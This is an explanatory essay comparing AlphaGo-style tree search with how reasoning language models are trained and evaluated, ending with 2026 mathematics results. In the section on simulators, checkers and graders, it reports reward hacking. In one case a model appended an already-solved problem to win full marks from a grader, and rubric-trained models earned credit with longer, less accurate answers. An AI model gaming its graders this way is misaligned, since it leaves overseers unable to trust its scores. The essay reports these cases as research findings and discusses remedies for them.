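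R1-Zero's developers highlight an "aha moment", in which an intermediate version of the model breaks off while solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again. But in the part of the answer they print, the new attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first one did. A word like "wait" shows that the model has interrupted a line of reasoning. For this to count as search in the narrow sense, the model would also have to consider a different line and choose between the two.

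The model could also have picked up this habit from its original training text, since people often write down false starts. To rule out imitation of other reasoning models, DeepSeek's researchers repeated the training on a mathematics model released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. The habit is therefore unlikely to have come from imitating other reasoning models, though it could still have come from imitating people.

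Of the three arrangements, reward-trained reasoning is closest to what Fridman asked about. A single network answers each question without an outside search program or a human-written search procedure, but it needed a verifier during training.

### DeepSeek's attempt to copy AlphaGo

DeepSeek's researchers also tried the AlphaGo method, which *DeepSeek-R1* lists among unsuccessful attempts. They had the model split its answers into marked steps, ran MCTS over these steps guided by a value model, and trained both models on the answers the search found. The improved models were supposed to make the next search better, as in AlphaGo Zero.

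The loop didn't work. Text offers far more continuations than a chess position, so the researchers limited how far the search could extend each node, and the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model that could evaluate a half-finished answer. They tried a separate model that scored each step of the reasoning, but dropped it because steps are hard to define and hard to mark as right or wrong, and because the model being trained could easily learn to score well without reasoning better.

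DeepSeek's researchers add that their failure doesn't prove that such methods can't work. MCTS could still improve answers when they used an already trained value model, and only the self-improving loop failed. *DeepSearch* (2025) later put tree search into the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematics tests, a record for that size, with 5.7 times less computing time. So tree search can help train a reasoning model, even though DeepSeek got better results without it.

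### When going back beats starting again

A model that can write 10,000 tokens can use them for one long attempt with backtracking or for many short attempts that don't build on each other. *DeepSeek-R1* argues for the long attempt. On the 2024 AIME, taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, far below R1's 79.8%. But GPT-4o and R1 are different models, trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from backtracking.

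Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, isolated the effect with small models trained from scratch. One model learned from complete records of a depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before turning back. The other learned only from the correct solutions the same search found. At test time, both received the same amount of computation. The backtracking model wrote one long search, while the other made many independent attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

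The independent attempts did better on CountDown, and backtracking did better on hard Sudokus with only about 20 of 81 cells filled in. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to depth. A CountDown puzzle with four numbers takes three steps, so starting again wastes little work. A Sudoku takes about 60, and a solver who has correctly filled in 40 cells loses all that work by starting over.

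Qin and colleagues give two more reasons for the poor result at CountDown. First, the backtracking model had learned the search program's inefficiencies along with its method, and tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program. Second, it wrote out more steps than it needed to. When they removed one intermediate step from the training records, the model did that step without writing it down and performed about as well as the independent attempts.

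Both models were then trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The depth-first search program that produced the training records solves 57% of CountDown puzzles. After this training, the backtracking model solved nearly 70%, and its pattern of mistakes no longer matched the program's. A model that starts by imitating a search can therefore improve on it. The other model became much better at its first attempt, but its attempts also became more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

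These results come from models with 17 and 38 million parameters, tested on two puzzles whose answers are easy to check. They still refute the idea that more backtracking always means better reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning add solutions or pick them out?

Training that only rewards a model's own successful attempts might do no more than make those attempts more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

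$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

Before reinforcement learning, a base model might solve an easier problem in 30% of attempts and a harder one in 2%. After training, it might solve the easier problem in 90% of attempts and the harder one in none. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the easier one.

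Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems in one test and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, picks out reasoning that the base model can already produce.

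A reply by Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explains the limit with the formula for $A_i$. The model learns least from problems just beyond its reach, because if all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every $A_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Their remedy is to find these problems by sampling 256 answers to each, show the model a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then continue with reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base model's, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. These results confirm the original finding about ordinary training more than they refute it, because the new solutions came with the help of a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that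 learning from a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve. Other studies that Cai and colleagues cite challenge the finding more directly, reporting that longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can also extend what a model can solve.

The distinction between adding and picking out is also less sharp than it sounds. AlphaGo's search picked move 37 from the legal moves, though its policy network had probably given it only about a 1 in 10,000 chance. A solution that turns up once in 500 attempts is of little use to anyone who can't check 500 answers, and turning rare good answers into usual ones is a large part of what search does in Go. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain every solution. Their result does count against the strong claim that rewards alone had taught these models kinds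 of reasoning absent from their earlier training.

### How small lapses add up

Even a model that tries alternatives may do so carelessly. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, propose three conditions for a systematic exploration:

- *Validity*: every step follows the rules of the problem.
- *Effectiveness*: the exploration reaches at least one solution.
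- *Necessity*: it includes no superfluous states, only those that it needs for finding solutions or ruling out dead ends.

Their main argument concerns a tree that splits in two at every point, is $d$ levels deep and has $m$ solutions at its ends. A systematic solver always finds one. Suppose instead that the solver sometimes overlooks a branch, and keeps the branch it needs with probability $q$ each time. Lu and colleagues give its chance of success as

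$$1 - (1 - q^{\,d-1})^m.$$

With $q = 0.9$, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 11 | $0.9^{10}$ = 35% | 99% |
| 31 | $0.9^{30}$ = 4% | 35% |
| 51 | 0.5% | 5% |

The column for ten solutions shows why a test with easy problems can mislead. The solver looks almost perfect up to a depth of 11 and fails most of the time at 31, though its carelessness hasn't changed.

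The formula somewhat overestimates the chance of success by treating the solutions as independent, because solutions that share an early branch are all lost when the solver overlooks it. It also underestimates that chance by assuming that the solver never returns to a branch it has missed. The formula shows how reliable each step must be, but it puts no ceiling on what a model can do. A solver that keeps the right branch 99.65% of the time would succeed at depth 31 in about 90% of cases, even with a single solution.

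To see how real models fail, Lu and colleagues gave them tasks with a known correct procedure and had them write in a fixed format that a program could check. In a game where the goal is to make 24 from 2, 8, 12 and 13, QwQ-32B alternated between the same two ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly tried $12 + 13 - 8 + 2 = 19$ but ended with a correct answer, $8 \times (13 - 12 + 2)$, so it solved the puzzle despite violating necessity. That condition is very strict. AlphaGo's MCTS would violate it too, because most of the positions it evaluates are neither finished games nor dead ends.

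In another test, six models had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. All of them missed a growing share as the number of orderings rose, and the smaller models did so sooner. The strongest model was OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, so the test doesn't show how long a list current models could complete. It also measures thoroughness more than insight, since a few lines of code would produce the full list.

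Apple researchers reported a similar decline in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero, and the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size. Critics replied that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, and that long lists of moves could exceed the models' output limit.

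The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of search. A simple rule gives every move, so the player has no alternatives to weigh, but $n$ disks take $2^n - 1$ moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks only 36% of the time. A model can therefore fail through slips in carrying out a known procedure, much as in the table above, so its failure is little evidence of whether it can find a procedure.

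### Is the text the process that produces the answer?

So far, the evidence about reasoning models concerns the text they write, and that text could contain a search that has little to do with how the models reach their answers.

A model's answer certainly depends partly on its written reasoning. He and colleagues cut the scores of several models by more than 50 points by replacing that reasoning with filler, and Ling and colleagues changed results by changing a few opening words. But a model can use its text as working memory without recording everything that matters. The backtracking model trained by Qin and colleagues carried out a step that it no longer wrote down. The training of reasoning models doesn't require a full record either. R1-Zero's reward depended on the answer and the format, and its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that performance fell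 slightly when DeepSeek's researchers added a reward for sticking to one language.

Models can also revise an answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and tracked which answer to a multiple-choice question it ranked highest at each step. In 32% of cases, the model kept the same top answer for at least three steps and later switched to another. The answer it dropped was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and accuracy was 34% higher when it switched. The switches look like corrections of a hasty first choice, but only 52% of them were to the correct answer, and a change in the top answer doesn't show that the model compared the two.

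Games make it easier to compare the search a model writes out with the move it chooses. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) turned the written reasoning of language models playing four-in-a-row into trees of considered moves. The models looked less far ahead than people do. Models that considered more alternatives played better, but search depth explained none of the differences in performance that remained after accounting for this breadth. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues found that deeper planning accounted for a good part of human players' improvement with practice. The deeper lines of play that the models write may therefore contribute little to their moves, though this kind of statistical analysis can't prove that they have no effect.

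*TsuGO* (2026) applies the same idea to Go problems in which the player must work out whether a group of stones lives or dies. Its prompts give only the board, the side to play and the task, so any tree in the answer comes from the model. The method records each candidate move, each judgement about a line of play, and each return to an earlier candidate. But the developers of some commercial models release only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out failed lines or put them in a neater order.

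The test for narrow search would settle more than any of these methods. Researchers could stop a model partway through its reasoning, change its written verdict on one line from losing to winning, and let it continue. If the model then chose that line without checking it again, the written verdict would help produce its choice. If it kept its old choice without giving a reason, the comparison that determined its choice would have happened outside the text.

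## What Go supplies to a search that open-ended problems do not

AlphaGo's search depends on five things that Go supplies: exact rules for simulating a move, a short list of possible moves, an unambiguous final result, positions whose value a network can learn, and unlimited self-play. Problems outside games often have only one or two of these, which helps explain why DeepSeek's researchers could not make AlphaGo's training loop work on text.

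### Rules that a program can run

Each MCTS simulation ends in a position that may never have occurred in any game. The rules of Go determine that position exactly, so after 50 simulated moves the board is the same as if both players had made them. The program can also return to the position it started from and try something else without affecting the real game.

With an inexact simulator, small errors add up, much as they do in a language model's written-out search. If the errors are independent, a simulator that gets each step right 99% of the time gets a whole 50-step line right about 60% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to about 0.5%.

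This problem arises when a step acts on something outside the text being written, such as a website, a customer or a chemical reaction. It does not arise in written mathematics, because adding a sentence to a solution produces the old text plus the new sentence.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026, Jang cites the video game StarCraft as an example where programmers can't easily build a search tree because they don't fully control the game's software. For systems such as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, developers instead hold one opponent fixed, train a player by trial and error until it beats that opponent, and then train the main network to copy that player's moves. This replaces search as the way to get better moves, but it still requires a real game to play and a clear winner.

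### At most 361 moves

A Go player never has more than 361 points to choose from. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has

$$(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$$

possible ways to write a 20-token step. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but even if only two tokens made sense at each point, there would be $2^{20}$ steps to consider, or about a million.

This undermines MCTS's selection rule, which favours moves that the program has rarely tried. Jang points out that a language model will most likely never produce the same step twice, so the visit counts carry little information. In the earlier worked example, the program divided 16 simulations among three moves and chose C, which had the most visits, with seven. If a language model writes 16 different sentences, each gets one visit and all 16 tie. Each sentence's average value also rests on a single evaluation. Even two sentences that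 express the same idea in different words count as separate moves.

A program can recreate Go's short list of legal moves by having the model propose a few steps and considering only those. But the right step has to be among them, and DeepSeek's search got stuck on mediocre solutions when the researchers limited it in a similar way. Jang also suspects that the selection rule is too greedy for language and would favour thoughts that are obviously correct but don't help solve the problem.

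### A certain result, and positions that predict it

Go programs use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which let a computer score a finished game by counting each player's stones and the empty areas that border only that player's stones. Every value estimate in AlphaGo Zero ultimately derives from results scored this way. Without such results, a search can still back up values through its tree, but those values may be meaningless.

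Besides a definite result, a search needs a way to tell good positions from bad ones during the game, because it can rarely follow a line of play to the end. A combination lock gives a definite result, but on a well-made lock a nearly right combination feels no different from any other wrong one, so a search has nothing to guide it and has to try every combination.

Positions are much easier to evaluate in Go than in open-ended problems. A network can often predict who will win, even though one stone can change what the board will look like 100 moves later. Jang compares this to weather forecasting, where we care about the path of a hurricane and not the wind speed at one exact point. Values are easiest to learn near the end of a game, when the board is almost full, and the network can work back from there to the middle. Jang says that 50,000 games of random moves on a 9×9 board are enough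 to train a fairly good value network.

Mathematics falls between Go and the lock. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 23 sets of problems. They used a process reward model, a network trained to judge the individual steps of a solution. Writing eight complete solutions and submitting the one whose last step scored best gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. MCTS reached 71.2%, which was not significantly different, and generated far more text.

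The judge was the weak point, often passing over a right answer even though at least one of the eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time. Its scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. To work around this, the MCTS program completed each line and scored the finished answer, which brings back the rollouts that AlphaGo Zero had dropped. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one model with one judge, so a better judge might change the result.

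### A better target for every move

Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero as many training games as its developers had the computing power to run. The opponent was always about as strong as the program. The games also contained positions that the current network would actually reach, which matters because, as Jang explains, a network wastes capacity if it learns the best move in positions it will never reach. A language model can also attempt a problem as often as its developers like, but they have to supply the problems and a way to check the answers.

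Jang uses an example to show how much more a program can learn from each game when it searches. Suppose two equally strong players play 100 games of 300 moves, and one of them wins 51 because it happened to try a better move in a single game. A program that copies the winners will imitate half the moves in each game, about 15,000 in all, and only one of them is an improvement. MCTS gives the program a target for each of the 30,000 positions, and that target is usually better than the network's own choice.

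Reasoning models mostly learn from one reward for a whole answer, so when R1-Zero answered correctly, its reward also reinforced any detours and any mistakes it had later corrected.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, expresses the cost in bits of information. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p$. Showing it the right answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. Marking its own attempt as right or wrong provides, on average,

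$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For an untrained model that has to guess one token out of 100,000, that is 16.6 bits against about 0.0002. The two are equal at $p = ½$, where each provides one bit.

Developers avoid the worst of this by starting with a model that already succeeds sometimes. R1-Zero began at 15.6% on the AIME, and at that rate a right-or-wrong verdict provides at most about 0.6 bits of information on average. That is very little for an answer of thousands of tokens, but R1-Zero's later scores show it was enough to learn from.

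Jang doesn't rule out a return of tree search for language, though probably not in AlphaGo's form. He thinks looking ahead along several lines might still help a model find a promising direction, especially in mathematics, where a solver can back up and see which paths failed. *PRISM-MCTS* (2026) describes a program that stores useful hints and known errors, which lets it explore fewer lines than an earlier MCTS method. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, MCTS methods for language models differ mainly in how they evaluate a step. Go's rules and final scores helped AlphaGo most with evaluation.

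### How search magnifies a judge's mistakes

A search that compares more candidates is more likely to find a right answer, but also more likely to find a wrong one that its checker passes. Suppose there is one right answer for every 1,000 wrong ones, and the checker passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. It then passes about ten wrong answers for each right one, so an answer picked at random from those it passes is right only about one time in 11.

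Drawing more candidates doesn't fix this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of submitting a right answer after $N$ attempts:

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

Here $a$ is the chance that an attempt is right and passes the check, and $s$ is the chance that it passes at all. The part in brackets approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so success levels off at $a/s$, the share of passed answers that are right. For the checker above, the formula gives:

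| Attempts | At least one is right | A right answer is submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

A checker that passed only 0.01% of wrong answers would raise the ceiling to 91%. So beyond about 1,000 attempts, a better checker helps far more than a longer search.

Real judges can be much worse than this one. In data Iyengar analysed, a language model judging answers to MATH-500 problems accepted 93.1% of the right ones but also 50.7% of the wrong ones. Having several judges vote hardly helped, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine votes instead of one improved results by up to 4.8 points.

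Comparing many candidates is also harder than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that language models judging research agents were less accurate at picking the best of five to eight candidates than at scoring one pair, especially when they had to follow a long record of the agent's work. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) describes 181 cases in which a search had found a correct plan and ranked it in the top three, but the most common plan was wrong. A checker that knew the tools' specifications chose correctly in 90 of these cases, while random choice would have been correct in about 66.

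With a poor enough judge, more search can do harm. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested this with beam search, which keeps the $k$ best partial solutions, writes $k$ continuations of each, and keeps the best $k$ of the results. They ran it on three models and 5,975 questions, and compared two ways of scoring the steps. Going from $k = 1$ to $k = 4$ changed accuracy as follows:

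| Model | Scored by the model's own confidence | Scored by a trained step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 0 | +3.4 points |

Their explanation starts from the assumption that each score is a candidate's true quality plus a random error of typical size $\sigma$. If a search compares one right candidate with $n-1$ wrong ones, the luckiest wrong one gets a bonus of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the right candidate is truly better. The bonus stays smaller than $\Delta$ up to about

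$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

candidates. If $\Delta = \sigma$, that is only two or three candidates. If $\Delta = 2\sigma$ it is about eight, and if $\Delta = 3\sigma$ it is about 91. A modest improvement in the judge therefore allows a much wider search.

The measured harm is less certain than the gains. Llama's average at $k = 4$ has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the fall of 5.4 points could be partly chance. The formula is also deliberately pessimistic, since it allows for only one right candidate. Because wider searches took too much computing time, the experiment doesn't show where the trained judge would have stopped helping.

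An earlier experiment did run trained judges past that point. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared search guided by a step judge with repeated attempts. On school mathematics problems, guided search was more than 20 points ahead when each method produced one complete solution, but about 5 points behind when each produced 32. On harder competition problems, it ended up nearly 30 points behind. In similar searches guided by a judge that predicts the final outcome, 77% to 89% of failures occurred because the judge had discarded every path that could still have succeeded.

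Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the final solutions was right. This favours repeated attempts, because the system does not have to choose which solution to submit. When Cinquin and colleagues scored only the submitted answer, MCTS and choosing the best of eight complete solutions performed about equally well.

These problems also occur in Go, where KataGo misjudged rings of stones. But each finished game still has a clear winner, so KataGo's developers could reduce the error with more training.

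### Simulators, checkers and graders

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for what Go supplies.

| Substitute | What it restores | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | Approximate simulation, and unlimited practice inside it | A short list of moves, a certain result |
| Proof checker | Exact simulation of formal steps, a certain result | A short list of moves, values for unfinished proofs |
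| Software tests | Real runs of a program, a fairly reliable result | A short list of moves, values for unfinished programs |
| Grading model | An estimated result, and sometimes estimated values for single steps | A short list of moves, a certain result |

MuZero showed that a learned simulator can be good enough for Go. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate the environments of text-based tasks. In two environments with fixed rules, one for household chores and one for science experiments, the models predicted the exact next state about 99% of the time. Their accuracy was 79% for an online shop and 49% for a varied collection of software tools.

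The researchers then had agents work out their actions inside the simulator, and replayed those actions in the real environment. In the worlds with fixed rules, including a text adventure, the replayed actions succeeded 91% to 96% as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. In the shop, they succeeded 67% as often. At 79% accuracy per step, a ten-step sequence would be exactly right less than 10% of the time, so evidently many of the simulator's errors don't matter to the task.

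General-purpose models predict the result of an action less accurately when the action has several effects. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models the full current state of a software environment and the code for the next action, and asked for the new state. All seven were nearly perfect when the action changed nothing. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 22% of the time when one or two things changed, and 4% of the time when seven or more did. The test was strict, because the whole state had to match and the models could not write out their reasoning first. A small model trained specially for the task outperformed all seven.

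Newer simulators keep an explicit record of the state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes one that builds a reference book about an environment from recorded interactions and updates a memory as the agent acts. Agents' behaviour inside it remained valid when replayed in the real environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) lists several projects that simulate websites to train agents or to let them look ahead before acting. All of these simulators can show an agent what might happen next, but not whether that outcome is good.

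The closest equivalent to the rules of Go is a proof checker, a program that confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It establishes with certainty whether a finished proof is valid. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, relies on one. But the checker can't determine whether a half-finished proof is promising, or whether the formal statement captures what a mathematician meant.

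Software tests are weaker, because a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Iyengar compared 17 models on a set of programming problems, using a larger set of tests to find wrong programs that had passed the original ones. The original tests let through 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are probably subtler, so tests that were adequate for one model may miss too many of its successor's mistakes.

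For essays or medical advice, developers often use a language model as the grader. The model in training may then learn to earn high marks without giving better answers. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that one model attempted a problem and then added a different problem that it had already solved. The grader gave it full marks, while its real accuracy fell to nearly zero. After the researchers added rules about the format of answers, training with this kind of grader produced better results than training on answer checks alone.

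Written criteria are meant to make grading more precise. For example, an answer to a question about chest pain might earn points for advising the reader to call an ambulance. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such criteria to train models on medical and science questions, and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

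Using a strong grader still didn't solve the problem. When the three judges used the criteria, they preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When they compared the answers without the criteria, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because 90.2% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer can be bad.

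Like the grader, the three judges are language models, so they may miss some of the same flaws. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a remedy for this kind of gaming, also measures it by comparing the grader with a stronger model, and warns that the stronger model is not ground truth. Go doesn't have this problem because a program can score the game by counting the points.

### A negotiation

Jang mentions business negotiation as a problem that is less tree-like than mathematics. Suppose a company sells pumps for €100 each, a large customer offers €90, and the company must decide what to say next.

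In a price negotiation, no rules determine the customer's reply. It depends on things the seller can't see, such as a rival quote or a deadline, so even the current position is partly unknown. The possible moves include saying anything, waiting a week or offering faster delivery. If they agree on €95, nobody can say for certain how good the result is, because the customer might have paid €97, or might resent the price and leave next year. A friendly meeting midway through the negotiation could mean that the customer is nearly persuaded or just polite. Two copies of a model could bargain with each other millions of times, but they would learn what works against copies of themselves, and someone would still have to define success.

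The seller could try the substitutes by having a language model play the customer while a program tests 1,000 opening lines against it and picks the one with the highest predicted price. Suppose these predictions are typically off by €2, and all 1,000 lines are equally good. The winning line will look about €6.50 better than it is, purely by luck. With 10,000 lines, the overestimate grows to about €7.70. If the errors aren't random, the program will tend to pick lines that exploit whatever makes the simulated customer too easy to persuade.

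A human negotiator also lacks all five conditions, but can still think, "If I mention our other buyer, they'll ask for a name, and I can't give one." This is a narrow search covering only a couple of moves. The formula from Dalal and colleagues suggests that a small search like this is sensible when judgement is rough, because only a few candidates are worth comparing. A language model can make such a comparison in its written reasoning. A separate program that compares thousands of options adds much less here than in Go, unless someone first finds a better way to judge them.

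## What results in mathematics, science and everyday work show about general reasoning

Results in mathematics are certain, unlike those of a negotiation, and in 2020 Sutskever proposed mathematics as a test of machine reasoning. In *Transcript for #94*, Fridman asked which feat would impress him, and Sutskever named writing very good code, proving very hard theorems, and finding unconventional solutions to open-ended problems. He added that if a system can prove an unproven theorem, it is hard to argue that it doesn't reason. Fridman expected people to say afterwards that the problem hadn't been hard, and Sutskever answered that at some point they would probably run out of hard problems.

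Neural networks have now passed this test many times. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the first success on a somewhat famous problem came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude's help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

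But the test is too easy if we read it literally. In 1996, after eight days of mechanical search, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. EQP contained no neural network, so its success is not evidence about what neural networks can do. If the systems of 2026 also relied on search, with a language model only suggesting steps, their proofs would support Sutskever's argument no better than AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol did. We therefore need to know how each system found its proof.

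### Three meanings of "without search"

When AlphaZero's network plays Go alone, it does without search in three senses at once:

- *No outside search program*: no separate program generates and compares continuations.
- *No written steps*: the network answers after a single forward pass.
- *No repeated attempts*: the network gives one answer, and nobody picks the best of several.

Language models can meet any of these conditions without the others. A model that writes one long proof uses written steps but may not need an outside program. A developer could use repeated attempts without written steps by collecting a hundred immediate answers from a model and keeping the most common one.

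### AlphaProof and the language models that won gold

AlphaProof, which DeepMind presented in 2024, applies AlphaZero's method to formal proof. It works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A position is the set of statements still to be proved. A move is a short instruction, such as "use induction on $n$". Lean carries out the instruction and returns what is left to prove. AlphaProof's network suggests instructions and estimates how far the proof is from complete, and a tree search uses both.

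In a proof, one instruction can split a statement into several parts that all need proof, so a position is only as good as its hardest part. That part plays a role similar to an opponent's in Go. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated millions of variations of each and trained on them before returning to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. Some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

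A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) compares this to matching the world's best high-school students. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. They read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs in prose, within the contestants' time limits. Neither used Lean, so no program checked the validity of their steps as they worked.

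However, DeepMind's model did not meet all three conditions, because it followed several lines of thought in parallel and combined them before answering, which is a form of repeated attempts. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, which could mean one long attempt or many. The 2025 results therefore show that Olympiad problems don't require AlphaProof's tree search or its proof checker, but not that one attempt is enough.

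Researchers have since applied formal proof search to open problems. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reports that the most capable agent in the study solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

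The study includes a much simpler agent, which has a language model write a proof, checks it in Lean, and repeats. This agent solved the same nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones, so the more elaborate design wasn't necessary for any of these solutions. Nine problems are too few to rule out a difference on harder ones. Both agents depended on a checker and repeated attempts.

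### Hundreds of results from single prompts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from one internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given.

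OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of these results from a single prompt. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a *Scientific American* report that contrasts this with the Navier–Stokes solution, which took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

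Leech and colleagues very roughly convert those three hours into 1 to 20 million tokens and a cost of $100 to $1,000, too little for a swarm like the earlier one. But DeepSeek's R1 generated only about 18,000 tokens on the hardest competition problems, so the average October result took roughly 50 to 1,100 times as many. At one forward pass per token, that means at least a million passes.

This is the closest counterpart to Sutskever's Go example outside games. One network, apparently with no search program around it, solved problems nobody had solved before. But the three-hour figure measures only the amount of computation, so what OpenAI counts as one agent could still have tried several approaches in parallel. Only ten of the results come with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders can't check how much the model compared alternatives.

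Publishing 372 results out of 4,000 is also a kind of selection, but guessing doesn't produce valid proofs as long as these. Many run to dozens of pages, and with 100 symbols to choose from, there are $10^{2000}$ texts of just 1,000 symbols. Selection would be a serious objection on a multiple-choice test, where anyone who guesses often enough will get some answers right. Here it matters for reliability, because somebody has to separate the good proofs from the bad ones. A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

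According to OpenAI, one of the most important results did not come from the standard procedure. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the middle line, at ½. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the middle line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip is now known to contain no zeros. Previously, mathematicians could exclude only a sliver that narrows farther along the strip.

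This means that the number of primes below $x$ differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. The full hypothesis would reduce this bound to roughly $x^{1/2}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, the first bound is about $10^{14}$ and the second about $10^8$, while the number of primes is about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$.

### Old techniques in new places

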